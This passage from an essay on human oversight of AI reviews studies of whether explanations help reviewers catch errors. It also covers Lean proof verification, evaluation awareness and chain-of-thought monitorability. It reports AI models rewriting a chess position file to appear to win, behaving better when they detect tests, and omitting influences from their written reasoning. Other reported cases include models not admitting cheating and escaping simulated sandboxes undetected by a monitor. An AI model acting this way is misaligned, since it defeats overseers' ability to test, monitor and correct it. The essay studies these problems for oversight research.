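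However, limits can also make a weapon less useful. After the loss of the F-18, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed the Patriot from combat. There were no more Patriot launches in that campaign and, luckily, no more missiles came.

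Someone also has to know what will happen when a limit is lifted. Putting the launchers on standby was a limit, and it worked until the tactical director lifted it without realising that the system would fire.

Limits on area, duration and number work best when harm increases with each of them. A weapon allowed to attack only one radar can still attack the one on a hospital roof. An AI agent allowed to send only one email can still send a confidential manuscript to the wrong person. Preventing these harms requires a different kind of limit, such as denying the agent access to the manuscript. To choose that limit, people have to foresee what sort of harm is possible.

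No limit of this kind would have helped April, the applicant a biased program recommended rejecting, because a program allowed to assess only ten applicants can still discriminate against all of them.

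## Do explanations make human overseers better at catching errors?

Explanations usually don't make people better at catching a machine's errors. In most experiments, people who see an explanation accept more of the machine's answers, often including the wrong ones. The exceptions are mostly tasks where people can use the explanation to check the answer.

### What would count as an improvement?

If controlling a system requires knowing its reasons, overseers who receive explanations should reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more correct ones. Rejecting a correct output can be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under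 extreme stress.

Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Both require people to answer each question before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards:

- Relative AI reliance is the number of times a person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, divided by the number of times she started out wrong and the AI was right.
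- Relative self-reliance is the number of times a person keeps her right answer despite wrong advice, divided by the number of times she started out right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a reviewer is initially wrong on 40 cases where the AI is right, and switches to the AI's answer on 30 of them. On another 20 cases she is initially right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer on 8. Her scores are 75 per cent and 40 per cent. When explanations are added to the AI's answers, she switches on 36 of the 40 but keeps her answer on only 4 of the 20. She gets two more cases right overall but catches half as many of the AI's errors.

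*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations from an AI that drew on several kinds of data. Explanations raised appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of data. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain came from participants accepting more of the right advice.

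Experiments are hard to compare because researchers measure reliance in different ways, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds little consensus on which is best. The most useful figures for an overseer are how many wrong outputs she accepts and how many right ones she rejects.

### Experiments before large language models

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people across four experiments to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the formula itself, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

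The formula added \$350,000 for every bathroom, so the researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the prediction was far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what it would predict. But people who could see the formula, in either version, stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, produced the same result.

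The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared for that group.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI was much more accurate than the people in earlier studies that seemed to favour explanations. Anything that made people copy the AI would improve their results. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT).

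On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent. When the AI also highlighted the words that most influenced its answer, they reached 88 per cent. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on this task or the other two.

Explanations made people more accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT when the AI was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people did somewhat better with explanations when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes were more obvious in this task, so participants learned to rely on it less.

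*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Providing explanations made no significant difference. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which automatically adds new experiments to this kind of analysis, now puts the shortfall at 0.35.

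When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's alone. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

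This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise AI that is better than they are. But the average effect could be near zero because explanations help on some tasks and do harm on others.

### Do a language model's explanations inform or persuade?

A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, right or wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such explanations help people who can't check the answer themselves. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them right, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

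The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first saw only a model's answers. The second also saw the model's full chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and the third saw a summary of that reasoning. The fourth saw an argument for the answer, which another model had written afterwards, and the fifth saw arguments both for and against the answer.

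| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning makes people accept a model's answers whether or not the answers are right. Their figures only partly support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but about as many wrong ones. The reasoning therefore didn't help them catch more errors, though rejecting fewer right answers could still save a company many needless interventions.

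The one-sided argument fits the researchers' conclusion better, because it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Arguments for and against reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

The participants were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83 per cent of the time, although the model that wrote the argument had not produced the answer. They rated the full reasoning helpful only 56.5 per cent of the time. When they did, they accepted 87 per cent of the accompanying answers, in an experiment where half the answers were wrong.

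*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) gives clearer evidence that explanations persuade people. People who saw only an AI's prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. People who also saw an explanation followed the AI more often overall but were less able to tell right predictions from wrong ones, so they were no more accurate. Persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide.

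Explanations can fail because they are false or because people don't use them, and each failure needs a different remedy.

### Explanations that are false

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) tested deliberate deception using GPT-3, a language model from 2020. In the experiment, 1,192 people rated how strongly they believed true and false news headlines before and after an AI said whether each one was true. Some saw only a misleading verdict, while others also saw an invented reason for it. As the title indicates, the AI was more convincing when it lied and gave reasons than when it was honest.

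Most bad explanations are mistakes rather than lies. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people notice such mistakes. Each of the 800 participants saw a picture, a description of a social situation, and an AI's judgement of whether someone's behaviour was acceptable, with a written explanation. The researchers had altered most of the explanations to include a single type of error, and they asked each participant whether the explanation contained a factual or logical error.

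People noticed 69 per cent of contradictions and 66 per cent of invented details, but only 39 per cent of important missing steps. Some of these detections were probably guesses, since about 16 per cent of people reported an error when the reasoning was sound. Those who missed an error agreed with the AI's judgement and trusted it about as much as people who had read reasoning with no errors.

Tone also affected how often people reported errors. They did so 41 per cent of the time when the researchers added phrases like "definitely" and "without doubt" to the reasoning, compared with 50 per cent when the reasoning used words like "might" and "perhaps". The confident wording didn't make people say they trusted the AI more, so asking them about their trust would not have revealed the problem.

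Park and colleagues also examined untampered reasoning from six AI models. The most common error was a missing step, which was also the kind of error people were worst at noticing. The experiment may slightly exaggerate the danger, because readers could have considered some missing steps too obvious to mention.

A model's written explanation can also contain a sound argument but misdescribe how the model reached its answer. A reader who checks only whether the argument is sound won't discover this.

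### Explanations that are true but unused

The apartment formula was a completely accurate explanation, and anyone who read it could see that three bathrooms added more than a million dollars to the price of a one-bedroom apartment. A note telling people to look at the apartment helped those who overlooked this, but a more accurate explanation would not have.

People often ignore the evidence that AI systems offer them. Search engines now attach links to their AI-written answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which these links reduced overreliance, even though few people inspected the evidence behind them.

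Ignoring the evidence is sometimes reasonable. If checking a source takes two minutes and the AI is wrong once in 50 answers, someone who checks everything spends 100 minutes for each error she finds. That is worthwhile for drug doses but not for restaurant opening hours. An employer who wants her to check must give her the time. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target, as one reportedly did with Lavender in Gaza, can't read much of an explanation. However, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such short checks were probably wrong.

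### Explanations that help

In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), explanations helped people both accept an AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones. Eighty people answered LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose questions so that the advice was right 60 per cent of the time. When participants saw only the AI's answer, they accepted 62.5 per cent of its right answers and corrected 27.5 per cent of its wrong ones. When they also saw an explanation written by the AI, they accepted 89.2 per cent of the right answers and corrected 47.5 per cent of the wrong ones.

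These participants' overall accuracy rose from 48.5 to 72.5 per cent, which was better than the AI alone. But even they left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected, and each group had only 20 people. Explanations written by human experts helped less, though these were taken from Bansal and colleagues, who had cut them to two sentences at most.

Explanations did not help when Cohen and colleagues used visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing part of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people were right 37 per cent of the time on their own and 50 per cent once they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their accuracy stayed about the same but their confidence rose. In a second puzzle experiment, people with written explanations corrected only 16 per cent of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups could have been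 due to chance.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, which is a plausible reason for such differences. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the AI's argument with the text and may notice where it goes wrong. A written account of a visual pattern is harder to check without solving the puzzle yourself.

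Fok and Weld's theory also fits the results of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which people relied less on wrong answers and more on right ones when they were given sources. People were also more cautious when an explanation contained visible inconsistencies. Sources let people check an answer against something other than the model's own account, though Fok and Weld warn that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

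On this view, knowing a program's reasons helps a personnel officer if the program rejected an applicant for lacking a degree and she can check the application for one. Knowing the reasons helps much less if the program predicts that the applicant will leave within a year, because she can't verify the prediction by reading a good argument for it.

### Can oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable?

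*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies and argues that governments rely on human oversight without good evidence that people can provide it. Green found that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms in the ways the policies expect, so the policies give legitimacy to faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. For example, a benefits office can buy a dubious program and answer critics by pointing to the official who approves each decision. If the program wrongly stops someone's payments, the office and the company that sold it can both avoid blame.

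Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and present evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the case and reject it.

The experiments support his first point for many tasks, but not all. They can't establish how often officials use oversight as an excuse, though it is easy to see why they would be tempted. Article 14 of the EU AI Act partly addresses the problem with its clause on automation bias, but awareness of the bias may not be enough.

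People who are more hopeful about human oversight have three main replies.

Designers can try to help people notice an AI's mistakes by pointing out unusual cases, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did, or by having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites laboratory studies in which highlighting a model's confidence helped people catch errors. But it also cites experiments in which marking uncertain words, or withholding a direct answer, often slowed people down and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) similarly notes that techniques that force people to think before they accept advice can make them reject more wrong answers only because they reject more answers of every kind.

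Much of the evidence on training comes from experiments that gave participants no explanations. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

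People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But this measure includes switches to the right answer, so it doesn't show directly who caught the most errors.

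Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. They analysed right and wrong advice separately. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the others 9.0 per cent. When the researchers counted only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for practice scores and other differences, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The cadets rejected right advice about as often as the others did.

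This is close to the improvement that explanations are supposed to bring, but training may not have caused it. The cadets had chosen a military career, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the comparison group. They were also better at identifying aircraft, with 77 per cent correct during practice against 52 per cent, although the estimates adjust for this. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove training made the difference.

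The cadets also paid more attention to what they were told about their adviser. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when told that it had been through extensive testing, and 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. The comparison group switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. This suggests that people who know a system's limits can adjust how much they rely on it, even if they don't know the reasons for its advice. Adjusting couldn't make the cadets more accurate in this experiment, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

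These experiments also provide a way to check real overseers, which is to give them some wrong outputs on purpose and count how many they catch. Airports already do this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. Without planted errors, it is hard to measure how often an overseer fails, because nobody knows which errors she missed.

Suppose the company whose program makes 10,000 decisions a day adds 20 fake harmful ones each day that cannot take effect. After five days, it has tested its reviewers on 100 known errors. If they caught 80, their true detection rate is probably between about 71 and 87 per cent. The company should also count how many good decisions they stopped, because a reviewer could otherwise pass the test by rejecting everything. It could then give explanations to half of the reviewers and see whether they do better than the rest.

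The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. Park and colleagues' participants caught far more contradictions than missing steps, so a test made up of contradictions would overstate how well a reviewer catches errors in a program that mostly leaves steps out. The company also can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

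## Can people control a system whose reasoning they cannot follow?

People can control a system without following its reasoning if they can state exactly what they want, check that they got it, and limit what else the system can do. Few tasks outside mathematics fully meet these conditions. For most other tasks, people have to rely on tests, and recent AI models can often distinguish tests from real use.

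### What a chess player can foresee

Someone who plays against a strong chess program can be almost sure she will lose, but she can't predict its moves. If she could predict them, she could play as well as the program. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, used chess to make this point in 2008.

Chess organisations compare players by their Elo ratings. If a player's rating is *d* points above her opponent's, her expected score (counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half) is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A program rated 700 points above its opponent should score about 0.98 per game. The ratings depend only on past results, so people can predict the program's score without knowing why it chooses its moves.

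A chess program's opponent and the person who starts the program can both foresee the result, but only the person who starts it has control. For her, foreseeing the result is enough. She knows the goal exactly, because the rules of chess define checkmate. She also knows that the program can only make legal moves, so even its strangest plan can't hurt anyone.

An AI agent that can use a computer has more ways to pursue a goal. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American non-profit, told language models to win against a powerful chess program and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. Some of the models changed the file that stored the position so that they appeared to be winning. Knowing that the models would try to win would not have been enough to predict that they would do this.

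A goal can also be less well defined than it looks. Suppose a hospital manager asks a very capable system to shorten the waiting list because she wants patients to be treated sooner. She can foresee that the list will get shorter, but the system might do this by scheduling more operations or by removing everyone who doesn't answer a letter. The better the system is at shortening the list, the more the difference between a shorter list and faster treatment matters.

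A forecast based on a system's excellent record can still be wrong when the system faces a new kind of situation. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is stronger than any human in ordinary play. Researchers trained another program to look for KataGo's weaknesses, and that program found a kind of position that KataGo handled badly. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this weakness and reportedly won 14 of 15 games in 2023.

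### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematics is the best case for controlling AI without following its reasoning, because a computer can check the proofs. The most popular program for this is Lean, which dates from 2013. Someone writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, since no researcher can personally verify every result.

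A person who relies on such a proof has to understand what the theorem states and trust the checker, but she doesn't have to follow the proof. Mathematicians worked this way before AI could write difficult proofs. In 2020, Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked others to check his proof of a theorem because he still had small doubts about it. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean without fully understanding it.

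In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. About 45 per cent came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

These proofs can be too long for anyone to read. Anthropic used AI to produce 13 million lines of Lean code for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. At five seconds a line, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about nine years to read them. But a mathematician who knows Lean can check a two-line statement of the theorem in minutes.

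Even running the checker can be difficult. According to the Xena post, Anthropic asked the writer to look at its proof, but the writer's computer ran out of memory. The writer told Anthropic that they could not give a verdict until the code had run, and Anthropic then provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The writer had put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files. The sandbox limited the code's side effects, much as the rules of chess limit those of a chess program.

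The kernel can also have bugs. As the post notes, Lean has had one that could have let it accept an invalid proof, and may have more. People can reduce this risk by checking a proof with other programs written by different programmers. They still need to know the checker's limits, but they don't need to know how the AI found the proof.

### When the statement is wrong

Xena gives an example of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

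People would discover this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous. Suppose someone wrote "*n* = 3" instead of "*n* is at least 3". Leonhard Euler largely proved that case in the eighteenth century. Lean would accept a proof of it, and someone who looked only at Lean's output might think it had checked the whole theorem.

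Readers of OpenAI's papers could easily make a similar mistake. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper's stated main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes a similar difference between what was claimed and what was checked. In December, OpenAI released six papers arguing that some spaces are topologically the same as the four-dimensional sphere but have a different smooth structure. One such space would disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to a separate report on a run of the code, Lean accepted a proof for one. The papers also claim that infinitely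 many exist, which Lean did not check.

Some statements are themselves long enough to be hard to check. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large area of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions. It says the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code had proved it.

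This is good evidence against some errors. A definition that wrongly left a real group off the list would have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But a definition that accidentally let extra groups onto the list would have made the theorem weaker, and it could still have been proved. So someone has to read the 5,600 lines, though that is much easier than reading the proof.

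### Tasks that nobody can fully specify

Programmers can use the same approach for some software. Suppose an AI writes a program that sorts a list of names, and the user requires a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that returns an empty list would meet this requirement, so she also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input. With a proof of both, she doesn't need to understand how the program sorts the names.

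An employer could require a hiring program to shortlist only applicants with the necessary qualifications, but nobody can write a formula that is true only of the best applicant. A commander can't write one that is true only of proportionate attacks, either. A proof can show that a system meets its written requirements, but it can't show that those requirements include everything people care about.

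People often rely on a system's record when they cannot follow its reasoning. Few people who check a weather forecast could follow the calculations behind it, but they find out the next day whether it was right. This works because the answers arrive quickly, mistakes are usually tolerable, and the atmosphere doesn't behave differently when someone is checking the forecast.

### Models that recognise tests

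People usually predict what a system will do by testing it and assuming that it will behave the same way in use. This assumption was false for Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2015, American regulators revealed that the company had programmed the cars to detect emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

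Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of humans scored 0.92.

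In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models, reported evidence that recognising a test changes how models behave. They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. The models took fewer of these actions when their written reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness caused part of the difference.

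AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then give the answers evaluators expect. One clue is inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses.

More testing doesn't solve the problem of an agent that behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent would break a rule in 5 per cent of real tasks, but it recognises nine tests out of ten and keeps the rule in all of those. The testers will see it break the rule about 0.5 per cent of the time. If they run 10,000 tests, they can be confident that the rate under test is between about 0.4 and 0.6 per cent, but the rate in real use is still ten times higher.

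People also behave better during inspections, which is why restaurant inspectors arrive unannounced. Developers can similarly make tests more realistic and watch what models do in actual use. These measures help, but the first sign of a rare failure may be serious harm.

Evaluation awareness, a system's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is the main difficulty for the view that people only need to foresee a system's effects to control it. Their forecasts might rest on extensive evidence and still be wrong for a reason the evidence can't reveal. Test results give a commander strong grounds for relying on a Harpy, whose list of radar signals can't detect a test, but weaker grounds for relying on a weapon containing a general-purpose model that can.

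### Reasons as evidence

Suppose two AI agents each refuse to delete a company's records during a test. One refuses because the company has forbidden it, and the other because the request looks like a test. Only the first is likely to refuse a similar request from a real customer. Knowing the agents' reasons would help someone predict what they will do, even if she could be responsible for the result without knowing those reasons.

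Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use an example to show that an adviser's reasons are most useful when the adviser has no track record. Bob tells Alice that an investment has a 99 per cent chance of doubling her money. She finds that when he previously claimed a chance above 95 per cent, the investment doubled only 65 per cent of the time, so she can discount his advice without knowing how he reached it. Charlie makes the same claim but has no record, so she asks for his reasons and learns that he has done almost no research.

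Someone who oversees a new AI model may have to treat it like Charlie. The model might have a long record in tests, but if it recognised most of them as tests, that record is a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere. Its reasons would then be valuable evidence, if people could learn them.

### How much does written reasoning reveal?

A language model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the most accessible evidence of its reasons. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended that developers monitor it alongside using other safety methods. They also warned that the ability to monitor models this way may be fragile, so developers should consider how their decisions affect it. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, two prominent AI researchers, endorsed the paper.

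Written reasoning is informative when a model needs it to solve the problem. A person who multiplies two long numbers on paper leaves a record of how she did it, because she can't keep all the digits in her head. If she can multiply them in her head, what she writes down may leave out how she did it.

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, it can leave out something important. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models questions with and without a hint about the answer, then looked at cases where the hint had evidently changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. When the hint went unmentioned, someone reading the reasoning would often not have known what the answer depended on.

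Asking the model afterwards isn't a dependable alternative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found that models which had tried to cheat in its tests did not consistently admit it when asked. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models were bad at following instructions about what their reasoning should contain. This is reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning is less able to hide something from a person who reads it.

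By December, several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI had warned in May that this was likely unless someone intervened. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the changes came faster than they had anticipated.

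Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

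The institute also told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it actually made. The figure for earlier models was below 15 per cent.

These results show that an overseer who sees only actions may miss more than she used to, and that written reasoning may be a less complete record of what a model worked out. They don't show that models often hide their reasoning in ordinary use, because these models were following instructions, and AISI gives no figures for how often they do such things unprompted. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64 per cent of its runs, even though the researchers had switched off its safeguards, and the 45 per cent figure excludes those refusals. The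 monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

The change seems to result partly from making models more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that when initial training makes models better at predicting text, they can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Later training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can make it better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI describes these two abilities as imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models improve. This matters to OpenAI because it calls the ability to monitor its models a core pillar of its safety cases, its arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use.

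Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its final output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and all three became easier to monitor. With other models, the training made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning. Encouragingly, the method doesn't require anyone to label good and bad reasoning. However, reasoning can predict an answer well and still omit part of what led to it. The researchers had also degraded the three models deliberately, so a model that becomes harder to monitor during ordinary development may respond differently.

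### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model is doing, and why, from its internal computation, without relying on what it writes. If they succeeded completely, it would matter much less whether the model's written reasoning was honest.

Tracing a model's computation can reveal that it did not reason the way it says it did. Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the size of the answer, while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as children learn at school, which is a correct method but not the one it had used.

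Interpretability can also help with evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with this recognition. Suppressing some of these patterns made the model misbehave somewhat more often. Tests of behaviour can't provide this sort of evidence about why the model behaved well.

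But these methods gave only a partial view. Researchers studying Claude 3.5 Haiku reported that their approach gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that it could take hours to understand what the model did with a few dozen words. An AI agent may produce tens of thousands of words in one task. As of December 2026, AISI does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning.

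Critch and Krueger worry that better tools for explaining AI systems might help engineers build much more complex systems that the same tools might be unable to explain. They also warn against training a system to give explanations that people find convincing, because this amounts to training it to deceive people whenever it makes a mistake.

### Is control of a superior system impossible?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks people can't fully control AI that is much more intelligent than they are, even in principle. One of his arguments, similar to the chess example, is that a person who could predict every decision of a superintelligent system could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as intelligent as the system. This contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent.

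Yampolskiy's argument shows that a person can't predict every decision of a more intelligent system, but she may still be able to predict something important. A chess player facing a much stronger program knows she will lose, even though she can't predict its moves. Similarly, someone using a proof checked by Lean can know the theorem is true without following the proof. Yampolskiy accepts that people may know a system's final goals without being able to predict the steps it will take. They then need to know whether any of those steps could do serious harm, which depends on what the system has access to as well as how intelligent it is.

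Another argument, from *On Controllability of AI* (2020), begins with a passenger who tells her self-driving car to stop. He distinguishes four ways in which the car might respond:

- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops as soon as it can do so safely.
- Under aligned control, it works out that she probably wants a toilet and stops at the next service station.
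- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders, and takes her to the gym because it judges that exercise would be good for her.

As the car relies less on the passenger's literal order, it becomes safer, but the passenger has less control. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement gives people both complete control and complete safety. He also puts the burden of proof on those who believe control is possible, since nobody has shown that it is.

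This trade-off is real, but people make it with each other all the time. A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate gives up some control over the operation but still decides whether to have it. Meaningful human control requires a system to respond to the reasons behind an order (the tracking condition), but has never required it to carry out every order literally. Yampolskiy is more convincing about a system that runs much of an economy or an army, because people couldn't list all the harms to rule out and might not notice one until it was too late to reverse.

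Critch and Krueger offer a more hopeful view of the problem by dividing successful delegation into three human abilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to tell it what to do. Control, in their narrower sense, is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed. For example, a chief executive needs to understand roughly what an employee can do and explain what she wants, but she should also be able to cancel his access to the company's computers.

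They consider all three abilities integral. But if control is a fallback for when comprehension fails, strength in one ability can partly make up for weakness in another. A user of Lean barely needs to comprehend the AI's reasoning, because her instruction is exact and she can reject any proof that fails the check. The Xena post describes using a sandbox to compensate for not knowing what 13 million lines of code might do.

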